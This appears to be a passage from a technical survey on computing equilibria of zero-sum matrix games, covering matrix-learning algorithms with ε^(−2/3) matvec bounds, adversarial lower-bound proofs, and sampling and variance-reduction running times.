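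### Finding the large directions of a matrix

The idea is clearest when both strategy sets are Euclidean balls and the payoff is yᵀAx plus a known term φ(x, y) that is convex in x and concave in y. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, and the largest is the spectral norm L. Mirror prox uses the step size 1/L. Suppose one singular value is 1 and the others are at most 0.1. A single direction then limits the step size to 1. If the part of A in that direction were known, the algorithm could handle it exactly and take steps ten times as long on the rest.

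The 2025 algorithm keeps an explicit model M of the payoff matrix, which starts at zero. It runs mirror prox on the unknown part A − M with a step size of 1/τ, where τ is smaller than L. The look-ahead step takes full account of M and φ, and this costs no queries because both are known. As before, z is the current point, w the look-ahead point and z′ the next point. The convergence proof for mirror prox needs the inequality

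⟨g(w) − g(z), w − z′⟩ ≤ τ·(V(z, w) + V(w, z′)),

where g is now the gradient map of the unknown part. The algorithm checks this inequality in every round. If it holds, the round makes as much progress as a round of mirror prox on a game with Lipschitz constant τ, and about τ/ε such rounds are enough.

If the inequality fails, the algorithm has found a large direction. Write B = A − M, a = w − z and b = w − z′, with subscripts x and y for the two players' parts. On balls, each divergence is half a squared distance, so the failure means that

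a_yᵀBb_x − b_yᵀBa_x > (τ/2)(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) ≥ τ(‖a_y‖‖b_x‖ + ‖b_y‖‖a_x‖).

At least one of the two terms on the left must therefore exceed the matching term on the right. Dividing by the lengths gives unit vectors u and v with s = uᵀBv > τ. The algorithm adds the rank-one matrix s·uvᵀ to M. This changes the squared Frobenius norm of B (the sum of its squared entries) by −2s·uᵀBv + s² = −s², a decrease of more than τ². The squared norm starts at ‖A‖_F² and cannot become negative, so the algorithm makes at most ‖A‖_F²/τ² corrections.

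Each round takes a constant number of matvecs, so the total is on the order of τ/ε + ‖A‖_F²/τ². A smaller τ allows longer steps but requires more corrections. The total is smallest when τ is of order (‖A‖_F²ε)^(1/3), which gives a total of order (‖A‖_F/ε)^(2/3). Karmarkar and colleagues call the approach "smooth-until-proven-guilty" because the algorithm assumes the game is smoother than it may be until a round proves otherwise. Their method is deterministic, and an earlier randomised method had reached the same rate.

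### Schatten norms and nearly low-rank matrices

The Frobenius norm is one of a family. The Schatten-p norm of A is the p-norm of its list of singular values. It is their sum for p = 1, the Frobenius norm for p = 2, and the spectral norm in the limit of large p. For general p, the algorithm makes a slightly larger correction, which replaces B by (I − uuᵀ)B(I − vvᵀ). This lowers the p-th power of the Schatten-p norm by at least τ^p. The same calculation then gives a total of

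O((‖A‖_p/ε)^(p/(p+1))) matvecs, for every p ≥ 1,

where ‖A‖_p is the Schatten-p norm. Two matrices with spectral norm 1 show how the bound depends on the singular values. The entries are for ε = 0.01, without constants:

| Singular values | p = 1 | p = 2 | mirror prox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 14 | 24 | 100 |
| 10,000 values, all equal to 1 | 1,000 | 464 | 100 |

The first matrix is nearly low-rank, meaning a few directions account for almost all of it, so the algorithm soon learns as much of the matrix as it needs. In the second, no direction accounts for much more than the others, so each correction removes only a tiny fraction of the matrix, and mirror prox has the best bound in this case.

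### Rescaling the matrix on simplices

The Frobenius norm works badly for ordinary matrix games. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random signs has a squared Frobenius norm of one million, so the limit on the number of corrections would be 10⁶/τ². The matrix's Lipschitz constant on simplices is the size of its largest entry, and a rank-one correction may not reduce it.

Weighting the entries by probabilities solves the first problem. Given a reference pair (x, y) in which every action has positive probability, each entry Aᵢⱼ is multiplied by √(yᵢxⱼ). The squared Frobenius norm of the rescaled matrix is Σ yᵢxⱼAᵢⱼ², the expected squared payment when the players use x and y. If no entry of A exceeds 1 in absolute value, this norm is at most 1 regardless of the number of actions.

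The same weights make the entropy divergence behave like a Euclidean distance. For a strategy x′ close to x, the divergence is about ½Σ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²/xⱼ, which is half the squared distance after dividing each coordinate by √xⱼ. This approximation holds up to a constant factor as long as each x′ⱼ is within a constant factor of xⱼ. Within such a region, the game resembles a ball-ball game, and the test and the correction apply there too.

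However, some probabilities may shrink from 1/n to nearly zero on the way to an equilibrium, so the players' strategies may not stay in one region. The algorithm therefore divides the game into subproblems and can identify in advance a region that contains a solution to each.

### The outer loop

In round t, the outer loop starts from the pair zₜ₋₁ = (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁) and solves the regularised game

min over x, max over y, of yᵀAx + α·V(xₜ₋₁, x) − α·V(yₜ₋₁, y).

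The solution is the next pair zₜ. This is the proximal point method, and each round is the implicit step that mirror prox approximates, with step size 1/α. The regularisation α may change from round to round, and the algorithm returns an average in which zₜ has a weight proportional to 1/αₜ. If Γ is again the range of the distance-generating function, the average satisfies

gap ≤ (Γ − Σ V(zₜ₋₁, zₜ)) / Σ (1/αₜ).

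With a constant α, the gap falls to ε after αΓ/ε rounds. Mirror prox can solve each regularised game in about 1/α matvecs, so α cancels and the total number of matvecs is still of order 1/ε.

Karmarkar and colleagues keep the sum of divergences in the numerator, which the usual analysis drops. Since the gap cannot be negative, the total movement Σ V(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) is at most Γ. They fix a minimum regularisation β and allow a larger αₜ only in rounds where the pair moves far enough that V(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) ≥ αₜ². The loop can stop once Σ (1/αₜ) reaches Γ/ε. Each round with αₜ = β adds 1/β to this sum, so there are at most about βΓ/ε such rounds.

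For the other rounds, Σ αₜ² is at most Γ and Σ (1/αₜ) is at most about Γ/ε. Suppose N of them share the same α. Then N ≤ Γ/α² and N ≤ αΓ/ε. The first bound is tighter for large α and the second for small α, so N is largest at α = ε^(1/3), where both bounds equal Γε^(−2/3). Hölder's inequality gives the same bound when the αₜ differ. Ignoring Γ, the outer loop takes on the order of β/ε + ε^(−2/3) rounds.

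The proof in the paper allows for subproblems solved only approximately, which changes the constants and not the exponents.

### The inner loop and the bisection search

The inner loop solves one regularised game by mirror prox with a model, in the rescaled coordinates. Because of the regularisation, each successful round brings the players closer to the solution of the subproblem, dividing their divergence from it by at least 1 + α/τ. About τ/α rounds, times a logarithm, therefore give a very accurate solution. Failed rounds number at most about 1/τ², because the rescaled matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of at most 1. The cost is of order

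τ/α + 1/τ².

Setting the derivative 1/α − 2/τ³ to zero gives τ = (2α)^(1/3) and a minimum of order α^(−2/3), compared with 1/α for mirror prox.

All this requires the solution to lie in a known region. Suppose its divergence from zₜ₋₁ is at most cα² for a constant c. By Pinsker's inequality, neither player's strategy then moves by more than α√(2c) in the 1-norm, and no action's payoff changes by more than that. Entropy regularisation turns payoffs into probabilities by dividing them by α and exponentiating, so the α in this bound cancels. Every probability in the solution is therefore within a constant factor of its value in a single regularised reply to zₜ₋₁, which takes one matvec to compute. The algorithm restricts the inner loop to strategies whose probabilities are all within a factor of 500 of those in that reply.

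The movement must be at most a constant times α² for the inner loop, and at least α² for the outer loop unless α = β. Less regularisation means more movement, so a bisection search can satisfy both conditions. The search first tries α = β and accepts it if the divergence is at most about 2.8β². Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between β and 3 until it finds an α for which the divergence is between 1.2α² and 2.8α². This takes a logarithmic number of trials, each of which runs the inner loop once.

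No subproblem costs more than about β^(−2/3) matvecs, because α is never below β. Multiplying by the number of outer rounds gives

(β/ε + ε^(−2/3))·β^(−2/3) = β^(1/3)/ε + β^(−2/3)·ε^(−2/3).

The first term grows with β and the second shrinks. They are equal at β = ε^(1/3), where both are ε^(−8/9). The algorithm then runs about ε^(−2/3) outer rounds, each using ε^(−2/9) matvecs.

### Reusing the model across rounds

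To reach ε^(−2/3), an algorithm must reduce the average work per outer round to a constant, up to logarithmic factors. The 2025 algorithm for two simplices discards its model of the matrix after each subproblem because the next subproblem has different reference strategies, and so a differently rescaled matrix. However, much of the model may still be nearly correct in the next round.

When the minimiser's set is a ball, only the maximiser's weights change. For these ball-simplex games, the 2025 paper also gives a version that reuses the model in later subproblems. Bounding how much the changing weights degrade the model reduces the total to ε^(−7/9). The argument relies on corrections that project only one side of the matrix, and it did not seem to extend to two simplices or to a better exponent.

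In 2026, Karmarkar and colleagues changed what the algorithm models. Let A(t) be the payoff matrix rescaled with the strategies zₜ. Instead of one model for a moving target, the algorithm writes the current matrix as a sum of differences between earlier ones, for example

A(13) = A(0) + [A(8) − A(0)] + [A(12) − A(8)] + [A(13) − A(12)],

and keeps a separate model of each term. Once the outer loop has computed z₈ and z₁₂, the difference A(12) − A(8) never changes. A correction to its model stays valid for the rest of the run.

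The breakpoints come from the binary expansion 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. This dyadic decomposition keeps the sum short, with about log₂ t differences in round t, and reuses differences across rounds. For instance, the difference between A(8) and A(0) appears in the sums for A(8) to A(15). A short sum matters because the model's total error is spread over its terms. If the total error is τ and there are k terms, some term is guaranteed to have an error of at least τ/k, but only that much, and the bound on the work needed for corrections grows like k². Using one difference per round would keep the terms small, but k would grow to ε^(−2/3).

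The number of corrections to a term depends on its squared Frobenius norm, which is at most twice the divergence between the two pairs of strategies. The algorithm therefore needs a bound on movement over 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. The ordinary proximal point method only bounds movement between consecutive rounds, which can be much smaller. With Euclidean distance, for example, eight steps of length d in a straight line have squared lengths summing to 8d², but the squared distance from start to finish is 64d².

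The prox multi-point method adds the missing control by penalising the distance from several earlier pairs. Every round uses the previous pair. Rounds divisible by 2 also use the pair from two rounds before, rounds divisible by 4 also use the pair from four rounds before, and so on. For example, the players stay close to z₁₁, z₁₀ and z₈ in round 12, but only to z₁₂ in round 13. For each spacing, the divergences between successive pairs at its multiples telescope as they do in the ordinary proof. With K spacings, the total movement over all of them is at most about 2KΓ. The limit on the number of outer rounds also grows by a factor of K, but K only needs to be about log₂ T for T rounds.

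The inner loop and the bisection search need only small changes. Leaving out logarithms, the total number of matvecs is

1/τ² + (β/ε + ε^(−2/3))·(β²/τ² + τ/β).

The first term accounts for learning the stored differences and is counted once for the whole run. In each outer round, β²/τ² accounts for the small difference between A(t − 1) and the matrix at the subproblem's reference point, and τ/β accounts for the successful steps. When τ = β = ε^(1/3), both per-round terms equal 1, so the whole expression is of order ε^(−2/3).

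The bound holds for ball-simplex games as well as for two simplices. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024) proves that no deterministic algorithm can improve the exponent in sufficiently large games. According to Wu and Fang's *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (2026), no randomised algorithm can either.

### Fewer queries, but not necessarily less time

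Without constants and logarithms, the exponents translate into these numbers of matvecs:

| ε | 1/ε | ε^(−8/9) | ε^(−7/9) | ε^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 60 | 36 | 22 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 3,594 | 1,292 | 464 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 215,443 | 46,416 | 10,000 |

The omitted factors can easily outweigh these savings. For a game with 1,000 actions per player and a gap of 0.02, the bound on the 2025 algorithm's outer loop is about 675 rounds, and each round takes dozens of matvecs. Mirror prox needs at most 1,382 matvecs in total for the same gap, and 1,000 matvecs are enough to read the entire matrix. The better exponents can save matvecs only in much larger games and at much higher accuracy.

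Karmarkar and colleagues claim to reduce the number of matvecs, but not the running time. Between queries, their algorithms solve regularised games that contain the model. Storage also grows with every correction. A rank-one correction consists of one vector of length m and one of length n, so in a 1,000 × 1,000 game, 500 corrections take as much space as the payoff matrix. Sparse games reach that point much sooner, because the corrections are usually dense. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with ten nonzeros per row, five corrections contain as many numbers as the matrix has nonzeros.

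## Impossibility proofs: how many matrix-vector products any method needs

A proof that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3 in large games must cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The proofs use the black-box model, in which the algorithm is given the strategy sets and a bound on the size of the payoffs but can get information about the matrix A only by querying an oracle. The model counts only these queries. The number an algorithm needs, called its oracle complexity, depends on what the oracle returns and on whether the algorithm has to play well in every round or only at the end.

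### Answers that fit many matrices

Most of these proofs use a resisting oracle, an adversary that answers the algorithm's queries without having chosen a matrix in advance. The adversary reveals as little as possible in each answer, while making sure that at least one matrix fits all the answers so far. Once the algorithm has returned a strategy, the adversary picks a matrix that fits and on which the strategy does badly. A deterministic algorithm run on this matrix from the start would receive the same answers, make the same queries and return the same bad strategy. The hard matrix has to depend on the algorithm, because any fixed game, even one on which fictitious play is slow, is easy for an algorithm that has its solution built in.

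The ball-simplex game for linear classification is a small example. Let the rows of B = −A be the labelled data points, each of length at most 1. The minimiser chooses x to maximise the smallest entry of Bx, and the margin γ is that maximum. A vector x separates the data if every entry of Bx is positive. In each query, the algorithm chooses a vector x and a row of B, and receives Bx and that row.

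Suppose B has two rows in four dimensions and the algorithm has one query. It queries x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and row 1. The adversary answers that both entries of Bx are 0 and that row 1 is (0, 1, 0, 0). The algorithm returns the natural guess, (0, 1, 0, 0), and the adversary sets row 2 to (0, 0, 1, 0). The guess has inner product 0 with row 2, so it does not separate the data, although (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 does so with margin 1/√2. Any other guess would also have failed, because in four dimensions the adversary can always choose a second row orthogonal to x, row 1 and the guess.

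### Multiplying from one side only

Kornowski and Shamir's *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* extends this example to T queries and T + 1 rows. The adversary makes each new row orthogonal to the earlier rows and to all queries so far. It chooses the last row after the algorithm gives its output, and makes that row orthogonal to the output too. The sum of the rows, scaled to length 1, separates the data with margin γ = 1/√(T + 1). An algorithm with one-sided access therefore needs at least 1/γ² queries in the worst case. The proof assumes that the dimension is somewhat more than 4T.

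The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, matches this bound. It starts at x = 0, finds a row whose product with x is not positive, adds that row to x, and repeats. Each addition raises the inner product of x with the best classifier by at least γ and the squared length of x by at most 1. After T additions, γT ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ √T, so T is at most 1/γ².

The bound also covers subgradient methods, which use only the row where Bx is smallest. To do better, an algorithm has to multiply the matrix by vectors from both sides. Nesterov's smoothing does this and finds a separating x in about √(log m)/γ two-sided queries. With 1,000 data points and a margin of 0.01, that is about 260 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10,000 for the Perceptron.

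Some oracles return less than a full matrix-vector product. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs et al., 2023) cites two lower bounds for such oracles in games with n actions per player. If a query returns only the players' best replies, which is all that fictitious play uses, an algorithm needs at least on the order of √n/(log n)² queries to find a 1/4-equilibrium. If a query returns a single entry of A, an algorithm needs on the order of n log n queries once ε is below order 1/log n. With full matrix-vector products, the number of queries mirror prox needs grows only with log n.

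### Players who have to play well from the start

The 1/T lower bound of Daskalakis and colleagues concerns regret, so early mistakes count. Rakhlin and Sridharan list the rules of their model: neither player knows A or how many actions the opponent has, each can store only a constant number of payoff vectors, and "funny bit arithmetic" is forbidden. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) attributes the bound to the first move, which is likely to be a mistake even if only one player has a real decision to make.

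Before round 1 the players know nothing about the payoffs, so their first strategies are the same in every game. At least one of the maximiser's m actions, say action i, has probability at most 1/m. Suppose row i of A is all 1s and every other row is all −1s. In round 1 the maximiser earns at least 2(1 − 1/m) less than action i would have earned. The players' regrets therefore sum to at least 1 after any number of rounds T, and the gap of the average strategies is at least 1/T. An algorithm that only has to return a good pair of strategies can solve this game with a single matvec, which reveals i.

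Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, constructs games in which the players keep making such mistakes. For every deterministic pair of algorithms there is a game with payoffs between −1 and 1 in which

R₁ + R₂ ≥ (1/12)·min(T, log₂ min(m, n)),

even if each player also sees the opponent's strategies and payoffs. When m = n, optimistic multiplicative weights matches this up to a constant factor.

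The adversary builds A while the algorithms play. In round t it adds the matrix ⅓(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)vₜᵀ, where u₀ is the all-ones vector, uₜ is orthogonal to every strategy the maximiser has played so far, and vₜ is orthogonal to every strategy the minimiser has played so far. Later terms therefore don't change the payoffs the players have already seen. The adversary also keeps entry i of uₜ and entry j of vₜ equal to 1 in every round. Row i of A is then zero, and column j is ⅓(u − u₀), where u is the last of the vectors uₜ. Each of the maximiser's strategies earns exactly −1/3 against column j, so every round adds at least 1/3 to the sum of the regrets. Because of the orthogonality conditions, only about half of the entries that are still 1 can stay at 1 in each round, so the adversary runs out of entries after about log₂ min(m, n) rounds. Tsuchiya obtained the final construction with GPT-6 Astra.

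This works only if both players have many actions. If one player has only two, some pair of algorithms has regrets that never exceed 4, no matter how many actions the opponent has.

The same games give a bound for algorithms judged only on their output. Such an algorithm needs at least (1/48)·log₂ min(m, n) matvecs to reach a gap of 1/6 or less. For a million actions per player, this is less than one matvec, so the result matters only because it proves that the number of matvecs must grow with the number of actions.

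### Why two-sided products are hard to bound

Before 2023, nobody had proved a lower bound for two-sided matvecs on two simplices. One reason is that a single query can reveal the whole matrix. Suppose A is a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros and ones. The algorithm queries y = (100, 10, 1)/111 and multiplies the answer Aᵀy by 111. If the first entry of the result is 101, the first column of A is (1, 0, 1), and the other two entries reveal the other two columns. Hadiji and colleagues prove that one query is enough to recover any matrix whose entries come from a countable set that the algorithm knows in advance.

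This trick needs unlimited precision, so it is useless in practice, but the model allows it. Many older proofs therefore don't work here, because their hard matrices have entries from a short list. In another standard technique, the adversary rotates the space after each query so that the remaining problem looks like a smaller copy of the original. This works on a Euclidean ball but not on a simplex, because rotating a simplex changes it.

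Hadiji and colleagues instead start from half the identity matrix and make small changes to it. In every equilibrium of a game close to this one, both players use all their actions, so each player's actions all have equal payoffs. If a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of every matrix that fits the answers, then both strategies must be linear combinations of past queries, and a vector with equal entries must be a linear combination of past answers. The adversary prevents this by adding a small vector to each answer, which is possible until about round n/2. Finding an exact equilibrium of an n-by-n game therefore takes at least n/2 − 1 matvecs, about half as many as reading the whole matrix.

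This argument gives a much weaker bound for approximate equilibria, because the distance that the adversary can maintain shrinks by a large factor in every round. The bound is of order log(1/(nε))/log n and applies only when ε is below order 1/n⁴. With ten actions per player and a gap of 2 × 10⁻²⁰, it shows only that a method needs at least two matrix-vector products.

### The proof of the 2/3 exponent

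Kornowski and Shamir raised the lower bound for two simplices to ε^(−2/5) in 2025 and to ε^(−2/3) in 2026, up to logarithmic factors. The proof is simplest for classification, with B and x as before. The adversary builds the matrix

B = (v₀ − v₁)u₁ᵀ + (v₁ − v₂)u₂ᵀ + … + (v_{T−1} − v_T)u_Tᵀ + v_T u_{T+1}ᵀ,

where every entry of v₀ equals a small number α. In round t the adversary waits for the query (xₜ, yₜ) and then draws two random vectors. The first, uₜ, has length 1 and is at right angles to all earlier u's and to x₁, …, xₜ. The second, vₜ, has Gaussian entries of typical size β and is at right angles to the earlier random v's and to y₁, …, yₜ. As in Tsuchiya's construction, later terms do not affect earlier answers.

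This matrix has a good classifier. Let x be the sum of all the u's divided by its length, √(T + 1). Then the v's cancel in pairs, and every entry of Bx equals α/√(T + 1).

The algorithm cannot find this classifier, because the adversary draws u_{T+1} at right angles to the algorithm's output. Let x now be that output, and let sₜ = uₜᵀx be its weight on uₜ. Regrouping the terms gives

Bx = αs₁·1 − (s₁ − s₂)v₁ − … − (s_{T−1} − s_T)v_{T−1} − s_T v_T.

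Each entry of Bx is the constant αs₁ minus random noise of typical size β√((s₁ − s₂)² + … + (s_{T−1} − s_T)² + s_T²). The weights go from s₁ to 0 in T steps, and the noise is smallest when the steps are equal, with typical size β|s₁|/√T. If B has enough rows, for every possible output the noise in some rows is close to its typical size or larger. When α is at most β/(4√T), at least one entry of Bx is therefore zero or negative, and the output does not separate the data.

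The last step is to choose the sizes of α and β. Each row of B has length of order β√T, which must not exceed 1, so β is of order 1/√T. This makes α of order 1/T and the margin α/√T of order T^(−3/2). The algorithm's error can still be as large as this margin after T queries, so reaching an error of ε requires on the order of ε^(−2/3) queries.

For games on two simplices, Kornowski and Shamir give the minimiser a second copy of every action with the payoffs reversed. The minimiser's strategy in this larger game corresponds to a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1, and the proof also works for such vectors. The proof covers box-simplex games too, for which the best known algorithms need about 1/ε matvecs. It is an open question whether the number of matvecs required for these games is closer to 1/ε or ε^(−2/3).

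Kornowski and Shamir add that the proof could be adapted to count only an algorithm's switches between left and right multiplication. Doing many products from one side before each switch would then not help.

### Randomised algorithms

These adversaries choose each part of the matrix after seeing the query. They can't do this against a randomised algorithm, because the matrix must be fixed before the algorithm draws its random numbers, so Wu and Fang draw a random matrix in advance. Colombo, an automated research system in their laboratory that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all of the paper's research and audited the manuscript using Lean.

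Let G be an N-by-N matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. After t two-sided queries, the answers reveal how G acts on at most t directions from each side. In suitable coordinates, the rest of G is a block with at least N − t rows and columns, and its entries are still independent Gaussians.

The proof concerns the smallest singular value of G, the least factor by which G stretches any vector. This number is typically of order 1/√N, but it varies from one draw of G to the next. Wu and Fang show that no algorithm can reliably estimate it to within a factor of two from N/8 queries or fewer. The known part of G also affects the smallest singular value, so the unseen block alone is not enough to prove this. Wu and Fang therefore add extra queries after the algorithm has given its estimate, to isolate a fresh Gaussian matrix with at least N/2 rows. The smallest singular value of this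 matrix is at least as large as that of G. Whatever the algorithm's queries returned, this value is very small with some fixed probability, and that of G is then very small too. Wu and Fang describe this step as the main part of the proof still to be verified.

Two reductions connect the singular value to games:

1. A fast solver for linear systems would give a good estimate. If we multiply a random vector by the inverse of G again and again, its growth reveals the smallest singular value after about log N steps. (The proof uses a symmetric matrix built from G and its transpose.) Each step means solving a linear system to high accuracy. Solving such systems must therefore take at least on the order of N/(log² N · log log N) matvecs.
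2. A fast solver for games would solve linear systems. To solve Hz = b, let the minimiser propose z and let the maximiser pick the coordinate and sign for which the error Hz − b is largest. Here H is the symmetric matrix, scaled so that its singular values lie between 1 and a constant times N. Keeping the payoffs within bounds shrinks the errors by a factor of order N, and looking at one coordinate at a time costs another √N. The players must therefore reach a gap of order N^(−3/2) before z is a useful solution.

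Setting ε = N^(−3/2) gives N = ε^(−2/3), so randomisation does not improve the exponent. This holds for ball-simplex games and, with an additional logarithmic factor, for games on two simplices.

### How many actions a hard game needs

Since min(m, n) matvecs reveal all of A, a game can require ε^(−2/3) of them only if both players have at least about that many actions. The deterministic proof needs on the order of ε^(−2/3) columns but, up to logarithms, ε^(−4/3) rows, so that the noise is large somewhere for every possible output. Wu and Fang's games on two simplices have only 4N actions per player, with N slightly below ε^(−2/3). Copying rows and columns turns them into equally hard games of any larger size.

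A smaller gap is never easier to reach, so the same theorem also applies when ε is below N^(−3/2). Combined with the known algorithms, it implies that the worst-case count for an n-by-n game is the smaller of n and ε^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors:

| ε | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

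With 10,000 actions per player and a target below 10⁻⁶, then, reading the whole matrix is close to the best possible strategy in this model, but only up to logarithmic factors and a constant. These can make a large difference at this size. The logarithms in Wu and Fang's bound reduce 10,000 to about 20, and Wu and Fang do not compute the constant.

### The 1/T bound for Euclidean balls

Ouyang and Xu (2018) proved in *Lower complexity bounds of first-order methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle-point problems* that no first-order method can beat the rate 1/T on bilinear saddle-point problems in general. Their hard problems have two Euclidean balls as strategy sets and a payoff with terms besides yᵀAx, so the result does not contradict the algorithms that need only ε^(−2/3) matvecs. If both balls have radius 1 and A has spectral norm L, the gap after T queries is at least about 0.85L/(4T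 + 9), provided that A has more than 4T + 8 rows and at least as many columns. For L = 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at least 20 queries. Mirror prox guarantees a gap of at most L/T in this geometry, so it needs at most 100 rounds of two matvecs each.

Ouyang and Xu fix only the spectral norm of A in their lower bound, which is on the order of 1/ε matvecs. On two balls, the algorithm that learns the matrix as it goes needs on the order of (‖A‖_F/ε)^(2/3) matvecs, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A matrix with m rows and spectral norm 1 can have a Frobenius norm as large as √m. The lower bound requires a matrix with on the order of 1/ε rows, so ‖A‖_F can be on the order of ε^(−1/2). The algorithm then needs on the order of (ε^(−3/2))^(2/3) = 1/ε matvecs, which matches the lower bound. On two simplices with payoffs between −1 and 1, the rescaled matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most 1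 in games of any size, so the faster algorithms can reach on the order of ε^(−2/3) matvecs even when A has many large singular values.

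## Running-time proofs: what sparsity, dimension and row norms buy

The black-box model counts all queries equally. But a query at a pair of pure strategies returns one row and one column of A, which take m + n operations to read, while a query at mixed strategies takes about nnz(A) operations. Algorithms that read only single rows, columns or entries exploit this difference.

The two example games in this section both have 10,000 actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a target gap of ε = 0.001. In the dense game all 10⁸ entries are nonzero. In the sparse game every row and every column has ten nonzeros, or 10⁵ in total. Operation counts leave out constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise. Mirror prox needs about L/ε matvecs, where L is the largest entry in absolute value, so it takes nnz(A)·L/ε operations, which is 10¹¹ for the dense game and 10⁸ for the sparse one. Jambulapati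 and Tian noted in 2023 that no deterministic first-order method for two simplices had improved on this running time since 2004; the faster methods are randomised.

### Sampling one row and one column

The minimiser's gradient Aᵀy is the average of the rows of A, weighted by the maximiser's probabilities, so row i drawn with probability yᵢ is an unbiased estimate of this gradient. In rock-paper-scissors with y = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the draw returns (0, −1, 1) with probability 1/2, and (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. The expected value is (0, −1/4, 1/4), which equals Aᵀy. Similarly, column j drawn with probability xⱼ is an unbiased estimate of Ax.

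Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan based an algorithm on this idea in 1995. In each round, each player draws an action from their current mixed strategy, and the opponent updates all weights as if that action were certain. No entry of the drawn row or column exceeds L, so the regret bound for multiplicative weights also applies to the sampled payoffs, and about L²/ε² rounds are enough. The total is (m + n)·L²/ε² operations, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for either example.

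One step of the proof is subtle because the best reply in hindsight depends on the random draws. An estimate is correct on average for a strategy chosen before the draw, but its errors may happen to favour a reply chosen afterwards. *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* (Carmon, Jin and colleagues, 2019) handles this with an imaginary player who runs the same update on the errors alone. That player's regret bound limits how much any fixed strategy can gain from the errors, and the argument changes only the constants in the final bound. The bound is on the expected gap. If the expected gap is at most ε, a run ends with a gap above 2ε at most half of the time, and a single matvec is enough to detect such a run so that it can be repeated.

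At low accuracy (ε above about 0.014 in the dense game), the algorithm finishes before it has read the whole matrix. It only needs to be able to look up or compute any entry in constant time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Sublinear Classical and Quantum Algorithms for General Matrix Games*, prove that even a rough solution to a ball-simplex game takes on the order of m + n lookups, so no classical algorithm can improve the dependence on dimension. Quantum algorithms reduce that dependence to √m + √n, but the bound they cite for two simplices, (√m + √n)/ε³, comes to 2 × 10¹¹ operations in both examples.

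### Variance reduction around an anchor point

A sampled row is equally noisy whether the players are far from equilibrium or close to it, and averaging out this noise takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. Carmon and colleagues reduce the noise by choosing an anchor pair (x̂, ŷ) and computing Aᵀŷ and Ax̂ exactly. For any other y,

Aᵀy = Aᵀŷ + Aᵀ(y − ŷ),

so only the second term needs sampling. The algorithm draws row i with probability |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|/‖y − ŷ‖₁, multiplies the row by ‖y − ŷ‖₁, and adds it to Aᵀŷ if yᵢ is above ŷᵢ or subtracts it if yᵢ is below. The estimate is again unbiased, and no entry of the sampled term exceeds L‖y − ŷ‖₁, so the noise disappears as y approaches the anchor.

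Suppose ŷ is uniform over four actions and y = (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25). The algorithm draws row 1 or row 2 with probability 1/2 each, and adds 0.1 times row 1 or subtracts 0.1 times row 2. Drawing uniformly from all m rows would also be unbiased, but when y differs from ŷ in only two actions, the average squared error would be larger by a factor of order m, because most draws would contribute nothing and the rest would have to be multiplied by m.

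The method only helps if the players stay near the anchor. It therefore solves a sequence of games with the added terms α·V(x̂, x) − α·V(ŷ, y), as the outer loop of the algorithms below 1/ε does. One outer round works as follows:

1. Compute the exact payoffs at the anchor.
2. Take about L²/α² steps with sampled rows and columns, each with a pull towards the anchor, and average the resulting strategies.
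3. Compute the exact payoffs at this average, and use them for one step from the old anchor to the next.

In each sampled step, the noise adds at most ηL² times the divergence from the anchor to the regret bound, where η is the step size, and the pull subtracts α/2 times the same divergence. The two cancel if η is at most α/(2L²), much as the movement terms cancel in mirror prox. With this η, the remaining term of the bound becomes small enough after on the order of 1/(ηα) steps, which is L²/α². The outer loop takes about α/ε rounds, so the total is

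(nnz(A) + (m + n)·L²/α²)·α/ε.

A larger α means more outer rounds and therefore more exact products. A smaller one means more sampled steps. The two costs are equal at α = L√((m + n)/nnz(A)), which gives

nnz(A) + √(nnz(A)·(m + n))·L/ε.

The first term arises because the algorithm must compute exact payoffs at least once. Mirror prox corresponds to α = L, where a single exact step replaces the sampled ones. In the dense game the best α is about 0.014, so the algorithm runs 14 outer rounds of 5,000 sampled steps each. The sampled steps in one round read 10⁸ entries, as many as the matrix contains.

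### Where each method wins

| Method | Operations for L = 1 | Dense game | Sparse game |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror prox | nnz(A)/ε | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ |
| row and column sampling | (m + n)/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| variance reduction | nnz(A) + √(nnz(A)·(m + n))/ε | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁷ |

Plain sampling is faster than mirror prox when ε is above (m + n)/nnz(A). This threshold is 0.0002 for the dense game and 0.2 for the sparse one, so the faster method differs between the columns of the table.

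Variance reduction is faster than mirror prox by a factor of √(nnz(A)/(m + n)), about 71 in the dense game and 2.2 in the sparse one. It can be slower by more than a constant factor only if the matrix has fewer nonzeros than rows and columns combined. Plain sampling is faster than variance reduction only when ε is above √((m + n)/nnz(A)). At that threshold plain sampling takes nnz(A) operations, the same as one pass over the matrix, so it is faster only when it needs less than one pass.

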